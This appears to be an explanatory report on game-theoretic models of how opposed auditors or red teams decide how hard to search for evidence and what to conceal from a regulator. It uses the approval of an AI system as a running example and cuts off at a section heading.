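# How competing evaluators with opposed interests affect the amount and quality of testing

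## What opposed evaluators are, and how testing is measured

Opposed evaluators are auditors, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or other experts who examine the same thing for clients that want opposite conclusions. Suppose a company needs a regulator's approval before selling its AI system. The company pays an auditor to test the system for dangerous behaviour. A competitor, which would gain from a refusal, pays its own auditor to do the same. Both auditors report to the regulator, which runs no tests and has to base its decision on their reports.

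Courts have long listened to both plaintiffs and defendants, and legislators to both supporters and opponents of a bill. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, describe the prevalent view behind these arrangements, which is that a decision-maker does better by consulting more experts, particularly experts with opposing interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, find the same view in media ownership rules and First Amendment law. The view may be right, but it tends to assume that the evidence already exists. Evidence costs money to find, and each side decides how much to spend knowing that the other is doing the same.

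In the example, the two auditors are the evaluators, the company and its competitor are their clients, and the regulator is the decision-maker. A court, a board, a customer or the public could take the regulator's place. Search is the costly effort an evaluator puts into finding evidence. It is more convenient to measure search by the probability of finding evidence than by hours or dollars. In *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012), an evaluator chooses a search level x between 0 and 1, which is its probability of obtaining evidence, and the cost rises faster and faster as x grows. An auditor with a search level of 0.6 finds evidence six times in ten.

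A finding is a piece of evidence that the decision-maker can verify, and it may favor either side. An evaluator can disclose a finding or conceal it by staying silent, but it cannot invent one. It also cannot prove that it found nothing, and the decision-maker does not see how hard it searched. The decision-maker therefore cannot tell whether a silent evaluator found nothing or is concealing an unfavorable finding.

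Concealing information and disclosing it can both be expensive. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the example of Honda, which US road-safety regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. To disclose documents, a company must have lawyers sort and redact them, and a rival may learn a trade secret from them.

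In the same paper, a client's payoff is the decision-maker's belief, multiplied by +1 if the client wants that belief high and by −1 if it wants it low. Each evaluator wants what its client wants, so two evaluators are opposed when their clients' signs differ and aligned when they match. The payoff is linear, so moving the regulator's belief that the system is safe from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth as much to the company as moving it from 0.8 to 0.9. Many real choices instead depend on a threshold, where a yes turns into a no only when belief crosses a set level. The evaluator still shares its client's interest in these cases, but a finding that doesn't move belief across the threshold gives the client no benefit.

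### Arrangements that look like opposition

If the company hires two auditors, or its investors hire the second one, the regulator has two evaluators whose interests are aligned rather than opposed. The difference can matter a good deal. Krishna and Morgan show in *A Model of Expertise* that consulting two experts always helps when their biases run in opposite directions. Their experts are perfectly informed from the start, though, so the result doesn't cover cases where each expert must spend resources to learn anything.

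The word "competition" causes a worse confusion, because evaluators often compete for the same client's business, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are the standard case. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when Fitch grew into a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P, the incumbents' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, which covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities, similarly reports that facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. These findings are correlations, and they are not evidence about opposed evaluators, because neither the rating agencies nor the garages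 were working for anyone who wanted a bad result.

Sellers who each test only their own product are rivals, but they also don't count as opposed evaluators, because neither tests the other's product. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies, each of which can reveal which patients its own drug works well for, or reveal nothing. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 1/5. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither reveals, and to 34% if both do. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Both therefore reveal nothing, whereas a merged company would reveal more.

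Finally, a neutral evaluator answers to someone with no stake in the conclusion. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with such evaluators in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Both plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking honest readings. Independent agencies measured again at the same places and found that 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. For half of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, rechecked a random sample of their readings and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely.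 The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Shin argued in 1998 that two opposed evaluators are better than one neutral evaluator, but Xu and Suen point out that his result comes partly from comparing two sources of evidence with one. A fair comparison has to account for how much testing each arrangement contains, and measuring that requires knowing how a test changes a belief.

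### How a test moves a belief

Suppose the regulator initially believes the system has a 1/2 chance of being safe. This initial belief is called the prior. One available test is 90% accurate, meaning that safe systems pass it 90% of the time and unsafe systems fail it 90% of the time.

In a group of 200 such systems, 100 safe and 100 unsafe, 90 of the safe ones pass and so do 10 of the unsafe ones. Since 90 of the 100 passes are by safe systems, the regulator should believe after a pass that the system is safe with probability 0.9. Only 10 of the 100 fails are by safe systems, so after a fail that probability should be 0.1. Revising a belief by counting how often each possible truth would have produced the result is called Bayesian updating.

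Before the test, a pass and a fail are equally likely, so the regulator's belief will be 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time, which averages to the starting belief of 0.5. The same holds when the prior is uneven. If 800 of 1,000 systems are safe, the same test produces 740 passes and 260 fails. Belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.97 after a pass and falls to about 0.31 after a fail, and the average weighted by 740 and 260 is again 0.8. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, call it a fundamental property of Bayesian updating that nobody can expect new information to move their own belief in a particular direction on average. Anyone who did expect this should already have changed their belief.

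Clients pay for a test before anyone knows the result. If the result will be disclosed whatever it is, anyone who starts with the same belief as the regulator expects the test, on average, to leave the regulator's belief unchanged. An auditor that already has an undisclosed failed test starts with a different belief, and will expect further evidence to lower the regulator's belief.

### Four things "more testing" can mean

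Someone who says that a rule would produce more testing might mean that each evaluator searches harder, or that total testing, the combined search of all evaluators, goes up. They might instead be thinking of quality, which is how often a finding is right, or only of informativeness, which is how much the reports together improve the decision-maker's choice.

Xu and Suen measure how informative testing is by the decision-maker's average squared error. A safe system counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. The error is the squared gap between that value and the probability the decision-maker finally assigns to the system being safe, averaged over all possible outcomes. With no evidence and a belief of 1/2, the error is 0.25. One result from the 90% test reduces it to 0.09, and certainty would reduce it to zero.

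The table applies that measure to five arrangements. The search levels are invented to show how the quantities can diverge, and are not predictions of what anyone would choose. The evaluators' errors are independent, and the regulator knows the search levels and takes concealment into account.

| Arrangement | Search per evaluator | Total testing | Test accuracy | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
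| One neutral evaluator | 0.6 | 0.6 | 90% | 0.154 |
| Two neutral evaluators | 0.4 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.142 |
| Two neutral evaluators, cheaper test | 0.4 | 0.8 | 75% | 0.204 |
| Company's auditor alone, concealing bad findings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 90% | 0.181 |
| Two opposed evaluators, each concealing what hurts its client | 0.4 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.181 |

When one neutral evaluator is replaced by two, each searches a third less than the single evaluator did, but total testing rises by a third and the regulator is slightly better informed. The gain is small partly because both sometimes find something, so the chance that at least one does rises only from 0.60 to 0.64. If the same two evaluators have a cheaper test, the regulator is worse off than with the single evaluator, despite the extra testing.

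Concealment has a similar effect. The opposed pair searches exactly as much as the neutral pair, and its tests are just as good, but the regulator's error is clearly larger. The error is no smaller than when the company's auditor works alone, even though the pair does a third more testing than the auditor.

Those last two arrangements have equal scores, but which one is more useful depends on the decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica use a stricter ranking, named after the statistician David Blackwell, in which one set of reports is more informative than another only if every decision-maker would prefer it, whatever the decision. Neither arrangement ranks above the other by this standard. A regulator that approves only if its belief is above 0.6 is better off with the company's lone auditor, who searches harder and so provides proof of safety more often. But a regulator that approves unless its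 belief falls below 0.4 is better off with the opposed pair, because only the pair ever provides direct evidence of danger.

### Does a rival make an evaluator look harder?

The table took the search levels as given, but in practice each evaluator chooses its own level based partly on what it expects the other to do. Their choices are strategic substitutes if more searching by one makes the other want to search less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to search more, as in an arms race. These terms describe how each evaluator responds, not whether total testing rises or falls. For example, if the company's auditor cuts its search from 0.6 to 0.4 because the competitor's auditor has started searching at 0.4, their choices are substitutes, but total testing still rises.

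Searching and disclosing are separate choices that need not follow the same pattern. Looking only at disclosure, Kartik and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators' choices are substitutes when disclosing is costly and complements when concealing is costly.

The 2017 article by Kartik and colleagues describes two plausible but contradictory guesses a layperson might make about how hard the company's auditor will search once a rival is at work. The auditor might search harder because it will need more good evidence to outweigh the bad, or it might search less because a regulator with two sources gives less weight to each.

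Compared with no test at all, a pass on the 90% test is worth the same to the company whether the competitor's auditor has presented nothing or a fail, assuming the company's stake is linear in the regulator's belief. A pass raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first case and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second, a gain of 0.4 each time. But if the company's auditor has no pass to report, it will be silent, and the regulator doesn't treat silence as if no test had been run. It knows that a silent auditor may be hiding a fail, so it lowers its belief in the system by an amount that depends on how hard it thinks the auditor looked.

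## Why a biased evaluator searches at all

The harm an auditor's silence does to its client is easiest to work out when there is only one auditor. The amount of harm depends on whether the regulator knows that the auditor has found something.

### When silence gives everything away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the label blank but cannot print anything false on it.

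Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first value an unlabelled box at the average, 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 would do better to print the number, so a blank label must mean 50 or fewer, which is 25 on average. Once buyers value the box at 25, a seller with more than 25 would print the number too. The argument repeats until buyers value an unlabelled box no more than an empty one. Grossman's buyers can work this out before the first sale, so they need no past dealings with the seller.

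Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything withheld reflects badly on the product, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

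Unravelling prevents an auditor from concealing its findings only if the regulator knows that the auditor is informed. Milgrom acknowledges that his model relies on this, since his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the amount of data uncertain and unverifiable, but doesn't work out what would follow.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe silence as getting the "benefit of doubt", since investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

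To see how far this protection goes, suppose there is a 50% chance that the apple seller never counted its apples, and that a seller who didn't count can't prove it. A blank label now comes either from a seller who doesn't know the number, whose box holds 50 on average, or from one who is hiding a low number. Buyers therefore value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. A seller who knows that it has more than 41 prints the number, and one who knows that it has fewer leaves the label blank.

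### How hard the auditor looks

Dye takes as given the probability that the manager is informed. In Xu and Suen's model, the evaluator chooses that probability, because it equals the search level x. The auditor and the regulator both initially believe the system is safe with probability 1/2, and a test result is correct with probability g. The auditor shows a pass and hides a fail, so the regulator sees either a pass or nothing and has to guess x.

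Suppose an auditor has 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems to test, a 90% accurate test and a search level of 0.55. It gets results for 550 of the safe systems, shows the 495 passes and hides the 55 fails. It has no result for the other 450, so it is silent about 505 safe systems. For the unsafe systems, it shows 55 mistaken passes and is silent about the other 945. Of the 1,450 systems it is silent about, 505 are safe, so after silence the regulator's belief that a system is safe should be about 0.35.

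In general, the auditor is silent about a safe system with probability 1 − gx and about an unsafe one with probability 1 − (1 − g)x. These add up to 2 − x, so the belief after silence is

(1 − gx) / (2 − x).

If the regulator thinks the auditor never searches, its belief after silence is 1/2, and the regulator learns nothing from silence. As x approaches 1, that belief falls to 1 − g, the same as after a fail. An auditor that is sure to have a result therefore gains nothing by hiding a bad one, and unravelling returns. At any lower search level, hiding a fail is better for the company than showing it.

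Now consider what the auditor gains by searching a little more. Any result it finds is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. A pass lifts the regulator's belief from its level after silence to g. A fail changes nothing, because the auditor hides it and the regulator sees the same silence as before. The gain from each extra unit of search is therefore half the gap between g and the belief after silence, which simplifies to

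(2g − 1) / (2(2 − x)).

In this formula, x is the level of search that the regulator assumes, since it can't see the real one. The table uses a 90% test and a search cost of x²/4, so an extra unit of search costs x/2. The auditor keeps searching until x/2 equals the gain.

| Search level the regulator assumes | Belief after silence | Gain per unit of search | Search level the auditor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
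| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A regulator that assumes no search is too trusting, because the auditor would then search at 0.40. A regulator that assumes 0.80 is too suspicious. The regulator's guess, x, is correct only when x(2 − x) = 0.8, so x = 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. Its belief after the auditor stays silent is then about 0.35. These figures were calculated for this report from Xu and Suen's formulas, without their small penalty for hiding evidence.

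### What the company gets for its money

In this equilibrium the auditor shows a pass about 28% of the time, which raises the regulator's belief to 0.9. The other 72% of the time the auditor is silent and the belief falls to 0.35. The average belief is 0.5, where the regulator started. The company bears a search cost of about 0.08, measured in the same units as the regulator's belief, but on average gains nothing compared with what would happen if everyone knew it hadn't searched.

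In equilibrium, the company's auditor still searches to avoid the suspicion its silence would raise, because it can't prove that it hasn't looked. If it secretly did nothing, the regulator would still expect a search level of 0.55 and treat silence as a bad sign, leaving the company at 0.35. Searching brings the average back up to 0.5, a gain of about 0.15 for a cost of 0.08.

The regulator is suspicious of silence only because the auditor can hide a fail. The first row of the table shows that the auditor would search even if the regulator weren't suspicious, since a pass would help its client and a hidden fail would do no harm. A regulator that understands this becomes suspicious, which makes a pass more valuable and gives the auditor a reason to search harder.

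This feedback makes the result very sensitive to cost. Doubling the cost of search to x²/2 lowers the search level to about 0.23 and raises the belief after silence to 0.45. Cutting the cost by a fifth, to x²/5, makes the auditor search until it is certain to have a result. So 0.55 is a useful benchmark for comparing arrangements, but it isn't an estimate of what a real auditor would do. The finding that the auditor does some search is more robust, since Xu and Suen show that some search is always worthwhile as long as the first bit of it costs almost nothing.

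### An auditor that must reveal everything

Suppose instead that the auditor has to show every result, and that the regulator can rely on this. Silence now means only that the auditor found nothing, so the regulator's belief stays at 0.5. Results that will be disclosed whether good or bad also leave that belief unchanged on average. The auditor therefore doesn't search, because searching costs money and the company can't expect to gain from what it finds.

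The regulator is worse off as a result, because its average squared error stays at 0.25, compared with about 0.19 when the auditor hides failing results. Xu and Suen point out that unravelling has the same drawback. If the regulator could see whether the auditor had a result, the auditor would have to reveal it, and would again have no reason to look for one. Grossman's seller and Milgrom's salesman already have their information, so neither has to decide whether to acquire it. A penalty for hiding evidence, which is stricter than complete freedom but short of full disclosure, weakens the motive to search without necessarily removing it.

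The finding that full disclosure removes the motive to search depends on the stake being linear and on the auditor starting with the same belief as the regulator. If the stake isn't linear, the motive can remain. For example, if the regulator refuses approval at a belief of 0.5 and grants it above 0.6, a company whose auditor must reveal everything has nothing to lose from a test and an even chance of winning approval.

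### Searching to win the decision-maker over

Suppose the auditor thinks the system is safe with probability 0.8, while the regulator's probability is still 0.5. The auditor then expects the system to pass a 90% accurate test 74% of the time, and expects the regulator's belief to rise to 0.69 on average. So it expects the test to help its client even if it must disclose the result. With a search cost of x²/4, it would choose an x of about 0.38, whereas an auditor that shared the regulator's belief would not search at all. If the auditor's probability were only 0.2, it would expect the test to lower the regulator's belief to 0.31 on average, and it would rather not search.

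Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, call this the persuasion motive. In their main model, the adviser and the decision-maker both want the decision to be as close as possible to an unknown number, and each one's loss is proportional to the squared distance from it. They differ only in their opinions of what the number probably is, and each knows the other's opinion.

For example, suppose the decision-maker's best guess is 0, the adviser's is 2, and a finding deserves as much weight as either guess. Without a finding, the decision will be 0, which the adviser thinks is too low by 2. The adviser expects a finding of about 2, which would move the decision to 1. Because losses are squared, halving the gap cuts the loss due to disagreement from 4 to 1. An adviser that agreed with the decision-maker would gain only from a better-informed decision, which is worth 0.5 if each side's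 uncertainty has a variance of 1. The decision-maker, meanwhile, expects the finding to move the adviser toward its own view.

Che and Kartik also find that an adviser searches to "avoid prejudice". When the decision-maker hears nothing, it knows the adviser may be withholding findings that contradict the adviser's opinion, so it moves its decision away from that opinion. The adviser therefore searches harder when its findings are private than it would if everyone could see them.

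When the two sides differ in what they want but not in what they believe, only this second motive is present. An adviser that only wants a higher number has no reason to expect that evidence will produce one, which agrees with Xu and Suen's result for an auditor that must reveal everything. The two kinds of bias reinforce each other when they favor the same decision. Che and Kartik find that a "zealot", who expects the evidence to support the decision it wants, searches harder than a "skeptic", who wants the same decision but doubts that the evidence will support it. On this account, a company's auditor that believes in the product will test it more than one that privately doubts it.

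### The cost in withheld evidence

The more the adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the harder it searches and the more it withholds. An adviser that thinks the number is high will hide moderately low findings but disclose a very low one, because a very low finding changes its own view of what the decision should be. In Che and Kartik's model, the range of findings the adviser hides is proportional to the disagreement. Xu and Suen's auditor, which cares only about the regulator's belief, hides every fail unless it is penalized for doing so.

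If the amount of search were fixed, the best adviser would be one that agreed with the decision-maker, since it would disclose everything. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses how hard to search, at least some disagreement is better than none. When the disagreement is small, the harm from withheld findings is negligible compared with the benefit of the extra search. But if the decision-maker tends to dismiss findings that are far from what it already believes, an adviser with an extreme opinion will expect to be ignored and will have less reason to search, so more disagreement is not always better.

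The case for an adviser that merely wants something different is weaker. In a numerical example from Che and Kartik, the decision-maker does worse with a slightly biased adviser than with an unbiased one. A biased adviser is better only when the bias is large, above roughly 1.4 when the decision-maker's uncertainty about the number has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A decision-maker that can't choose its evaluators has no guarantee that their bias will be useful, and regulators usually can't choose theirs.

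The persuasion motive also depends on who makes the decision. In Che and Kartik's model, when everyone can see the findings, an adviser searches less if it makes the decision itself, because it no longer has anyone to convince. By the same reasoning, an auditor whose certificate is final has less reason to search than one that must convince a regulator.

Che and Kartik offer only thin evidence that people behave this way. They mention a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent. This fits the idea that disagreement makes people work harder to persuade, but a dissent also gives the majority more arguments to answer, and an opinion's length is a poor measure of the work behind it.

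## Whether an evaluator searches less when an opposed rival also reports

The company's auditor searches at a level of about 0.55 when working alone with a 90% accurate test. Suppose the competitor also hires an auditor, with an equally accurate test and the same costs. This second auditor shows fails and hides passes. Kartik and colleagues argue in their 2017 article that each of these opposed auditors will search less than it would alone. In the running example, each searches at about 0.43.

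### The argument

An auditor benefits from searching only when it finds a result it will show, and the company's auditor hides fails. The value of its searching therefore comes entirely from the systems that would have passed, and depends on how much the company loses when its auditor misses a pass.

Suppose first that the auditor finds a pass and shows it. Without a rival, the regulator's belief that the system is safe rises to 0.9. A system that has passed one 90% test will fail a second, separate one 18% of the time, so a rival with a search level of 0.43 will have a fail to show in about 8% of these cases. The fail cancels the pass, and the belief drops to 0.5. In the other 92% of cases, the rival is silent. It would have shown a fail if it had one, so its silence is slight evidence that the system is safe, and the belief rises to about 0.93. The average is still 0.9. Once the auditor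 has shown the pass, it knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so it can't expect the rival's report to move the regulator's belief up or down on average.

Suppose instead that the auditor misses the pass and has nothing to show. A regulator that expects a search level of 0.43 suspects that the auditor is hiding a fail, and lowers its belief that the system is safe to 0.39. That is too pessimistic, because a system with a pass to find is safe nine times in ten. The rival's report will usually correct some of the pessimism. In 8% of cases the rival shows a fail and the belief falls to 0.07. In the other 92% both auditors are silent, the two silences offset each other, and the belief returns to 0.5. The rival's report therefore raises the average belief from 0.39 to 0.47.

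| When there is a pass to find | Belief without a rival | Rival shows a fail (8%) | Rival is silent (92%) | Average belief with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor shows the pass | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Auditor misses the pass | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The rival doesn't change the average belief after a pass, but it raises the average belief after a missed pass. The company therefore loses 0.43 instead of 0.51 when the auditor misses a pass, so the auditor has less reason to search. This is true even if the auditor doesn't know it has missed one, because when it decides how hard to search, it considers the cases in which there is a pass to find and expects the rival's report to reduce the company's loss in those cases.

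### From 0.55 to 0.43

An extra unit of search costs x/2 and turns up a pass half the time, so the auditor keeps searching until

x = 0.9 − (the belief it expects if it misses a pass).

This gives about 0.55 (0.9 − 0.347) for an evaluator working alone and about 0.43 (0.9 − 0.466) for one with an opposed rival. The second figure follows from Xu and Suen's equations for two evaluators, assuming no penalty for hiding evidence.

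The auditor's search level falls in two steps. If the regulator still expected a level of 0.55, the rival's report would raise the expected belief after a missed pass from 0.35 to 0.42, and the auditor would cut its search to about 0.48. But the regulator anticipates this cut and becomes less suspicious of silence, which further weakens the auditor's motive to search, and the level settles at 0.43.

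The next table shows how the company's auditor responds to other levels of search by the rival, assuming that the regulator guesses both levels correctly.

| Rival's search level | Company's auditor's search level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.16 |

Each auditor searches less when the other searches more, so their choices are strategic substitutes. When both search at a level of 0.43, neither wants to change. The company's auditor would still do some searching even if the competitor's auditor were certain to have a result. Each searches about a fifth less than it would alone, but together they search more than one would alone. This doesn't establish whether the regulator gains overall.

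Xu and Suen also explain the result by comparing what the auditor expects after each possible outcome of its search. Without a rival, the regulator's belief is the same whether the auditor hides a fail or has no result, at 0.39 if the regulator expects a search level of 0.43. With a rival, an auditor hiding a fail expects a belief of only 0.35, because the rival may well find a fail too. An auditor with no result expects 0.41, because it knows that it is hiding nothing, while the regulator suspects that it is. Searching replaces having no result with an equal chance of a pass or a fail. The rival makes having no result better for the auditor and having a fail worse, and both changes discourage search.

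### The theorem behind the correction

The argument relies on the auditor expecting the rival's report to move the regulator's belief toward what the auditor thinks is true. Kartik, Lee and Suen prove this as a general theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (2021), the published version of their 2019 paper. If two people start with different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

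Suppose Anne thinks a system is safe with probability 0.9, Bob thinks the probability is 0.35, and each knows what the other believes. Bob is about to see the result of a test that is 65% accurate. A pass would raise his belief to 0.50 and a fail would lower it to 0.22. Anne expects a pass 62% of the time, so on average she expects Bob to end up at about 0.40. If the test is 90% accurate, a pass would take Bob to 0.83 and a fail to 0.06. Anne then expects a pass 82% of the time and expects Bob to end up at 0.69. A perfect test would take him to 1 or 0. Anne thinks it would take him to 1 nine times in ten, so she expects him to end up at 0.9 on average, which is her own belief.

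Bob expects his average belief to stay at 0.35 whichever test he sees. He agrees with Anne about how he should react to each result, but he expects fewer passes than she does.

The calculation is simpler when Bob's new estimate is a weighted average of his old one and the evidence. If the evidence gets weight α, Anne expects Bob to end up at

(1 − α) × Bob's estimate + α × Anne's estimate.

In Che and Kartik's example, α was one half. The adviser's best guess was 2, and the adviser expected a finding to move the decision from 0 to 1.

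When there are only two possible truths, such as safe and unsafe, the theorem needs no special conditions. With more than two, the beliefs and the evidence must be ordered consistently, so that a higher test result always points toward a higher true value. The theorem also applies only to averages. Anne and Bob both expect the gap between their beliefs to shrink on average, but a fail on the 65% test would lower Anne's belief to 0.83 and Bob's to 0.22, widening the gap from 0.55 to about 0.60.

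Unlike Anne and Bob, the auditor and the regulator start with the same belief. Their beliefs diverge when the auditor has information that the regulator lacks, or when the auditor considers what it would have learned from a missed pass. The theorem also applies here, with the rival's report in place of Bob's test. A rival that searches harder sends a more informative report, so the auditor expects that report to correct more of the regulator's mistake.

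### Do people expect others to be corrected?

The theorem describes people who update their beliefs perfectly and expect others to do the same. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether real people expect this of others. In 2024 they recruited about 600 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and split them into three groups. They used twelve true-or-false statements, for example that rhino horn is made of keratin, or that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid.

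Members of one group gave the probability that a statement was true, saw a signal that was either 65% or 90% accurate, and revised their answer. Members of a second group gave their own probability for the statement, then learned the starting probability of some people in the first group and how accurate those people's signals were, but not what the signals were. They then predicted the average revised probability and could win a $10 bonus for predicting it well. The third group predicted how someone would react to a particular signal.

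People whose belief was within five percentage points of the others' starting belief predicted little change on average, as Bayesian updating requires. People whose belief was further away predicted that the evidence would move the others toward it, by about 12 points with the 65% signal and 17 points with the 90% signal.

The direction of the effect agrees with the theorem, but the theorem implies that accuracy should matter much more. In Anne and Bob's case, the corresponding movements are 5 and 34 points. In the experiment, accuracy made a large difference only when the two beliefs started more than 40 points apart, and it made none for politically charged statements. Agranov and Detkova attribute this mainly to participants expecting others to react to weak and strong signals in much the same way. Participants also underestimated how much others would react to evidence.

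The experiment supports the idea that an auditor would expect a rival's report to correct a mistaken regulator. It gives much weaker support to the prediction that the auditor searches less as the rival searches more. An auditor who thought like these participants would respond to having a rival but pay little attention to how much the rival searched. But the participants didn't choose how much to search and had no client to please, because Agranov and Detkova kept strategy out of the task so that they could study expectations separately.

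### Why this is not free-riding

Free-riding, or doing less of a shared task because somebody else will do it, might explain why two auditors working for the company would each search less. It can't explain why opposed auditors search less, because the competitor's auditor is looking for fails and will never show a pass on the company's behalf.

If a system has a pass to find, it is probably safe, and this helps the company. The competitor's auditor will probably find no fail to show, and the regulator will take that auditor's silence as a good sign. The company's auditor is relying on what the evidence is likely to be, and would do so however much the rival wanted to harm the company.

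Kartik and colleagues use a similar argument in their 2026 paper on disclosure to rule out free-riding as the explanation for their results. The effect of a second evaluator depends on how the decision-maker's belief differs from what the first evaluator knows, regardless of which way either evaluator wants to push that belief.

If the company's investors hire the second auditor, the two auditors are aligned, since both show passes and hide fails. Each then searches at about 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 for opposed auditors, so most of the fall from 0.55 occurs whichever side the second auditor is on. Xu and Suen prove that aligned evaluators always search less than opposed ones in their model. In the example, they search less because an aligned auditor can correct the regulator's mistake by showing a pass of its own, which is stronger evidence than an opposed auditor's silence.

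The company gains when its competitor also hires an auditor. The regulator's belief averages 0.5 with or without the rival auditor, but the company's search cost falls from about 0.08 to 0.05. Because the regulator has a second report, it gives less weight to silence from the company's own auditor, so the company spends less on search to avoid that silence.

### What the argument assumes

Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of linear stakes is key to their analysis. After the auditor shows a pass, the rival's report either lowers the belief to 0.5 or raises it to 0.93. The company is indifferent between this gamble and a belief that stays at 0.9 for sure only if it values every increase in belief equally.

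This indifference can disappear when the regulator uses a threshold, and a rival can then make searching either more or less valuable to the auditor. Suppose the regulator approves the system only if its belief is above 0.92. A pass raises the belief only to 0.9, so an auditor working alone has no reason to search. If a rival is searching at 0.43, a pass followed by the rival's silence raises the belief to 0.93 and wins approval, so the auditor now has a reason to search. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, a pass always wins approval when the auditor works alone but fails to win it 8% of the time when the rival is also searching, so the rival makes searching less valuable.

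A linear stake is a reasonable approximation when many customers with different standards decide separately whether to buy, or when a share price moves with investors' beliefs. It fits a single decision to approve or refuse much less well, unless the company thinks the regulator's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In that case, the company's chance of approval equals the regulator's belief, so its stake is linear.

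The argument assumes that the two auditors' test results are independent given whether the system is safe. Both tests are more likely to pass a safe system than an unsafe one, but a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in the other more likely. The regulator can then treat the rival's report as new evidence. Red teams that devise their own attacks may come close to meeting this assumption, but auditors who run the same published test on the same system don't, because any flaw in the test affects both results.

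The theorem doesn't cover overlapping evidence, but Kartik and colleagues analyze a case of it separately. In the running example, overlap strengthens the conclusion. Suppose both auditors would get the same result if they found one. When the company's auditor misses a pass, the rival has no fail to show, so both are silent and the belief returns to 0.5. Each auditor then searches at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, which is less than when their evidence was independent.

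Missing a pass hurts an auditor because the regulator can't see how much it searched, so an auditor that secretly cuts back still faces the same suspicion. If the regulator could see the search level, an auditor that hadn't searched would leave the regulator's belief at 0.5, and one that had searched could expect no better on average. With a linear stake, neither auditor would then search, and a rival would have no effect.

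Some kinds of search are easier for a regulator to observe than others. An auditor can show its invoices or a log of the tests it ran, and a regulator that knows the standard procedure can judge whether the list is complete. A red team's effort is harder to judge, because an hour of inventive attacks looks the same on an invoice as an hour of repeating old ones. A client can also run tests privately before it hires anyone.

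In the model, the auditors report simultaneously. Each decides how hard to search before it knows what the other has found, so it responds to what it expects from its rival. In practice, one side often goes first. A company may submit evidence with its application, and a competitor may then object.

Suppose the competitor's auditor searches at 0.43 and reports any fail it finds before the company's auditor starts work. If it reports a fail, a pass becomes unlikely and would only bring the belief back to 0.5, so the company's auditor searches at about 0.15. If it reports nothing, a pass becomes more likely, and the company's auditor searches at about 0.57, slightly more than it would with no rival. The average is about 0.48, so an auditor that can wait for its rival's report still searches less on average than one working alone. This calculation holds the rival's search fixed, although a rival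 that knew it was going first might choose a different level.

The evaluators in the model care about the decision-maker's belief because their clients do, and the decision-maker can't promise them anything in return for their work. An auditor on a flat fee fits this only loosely, because it gains nothing directly from a favorable belief and may search on its client's behalf mainly to be hired again. A red team that earns a bounty for every flaw it finds has a reason to search even if its report would have no effect on the regulator. A second evaluator's report doesn't weaken that reason unless the bounty goes only to whoever finds the flaw first.

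Kartik and colleagues contrast their model with earlier work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which the decision-maker commits in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. Most of that work is about evaluators who have no interest of their own in the decision and search only because of how they are paid. Opposition can make such evaluators search more.

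## When opposition makes evaluators search more

An evaluator searches less against an opposed rival when both search once, at the same time and at the same cost, and when every change in the regulator's belief matters equally to their clients. Changing how the evaluators are paid, how the regulator decides, when the evidence arrives or what search costs each side can alter that result, but doesn't always lead to more search.

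### Pay that depends on the decision

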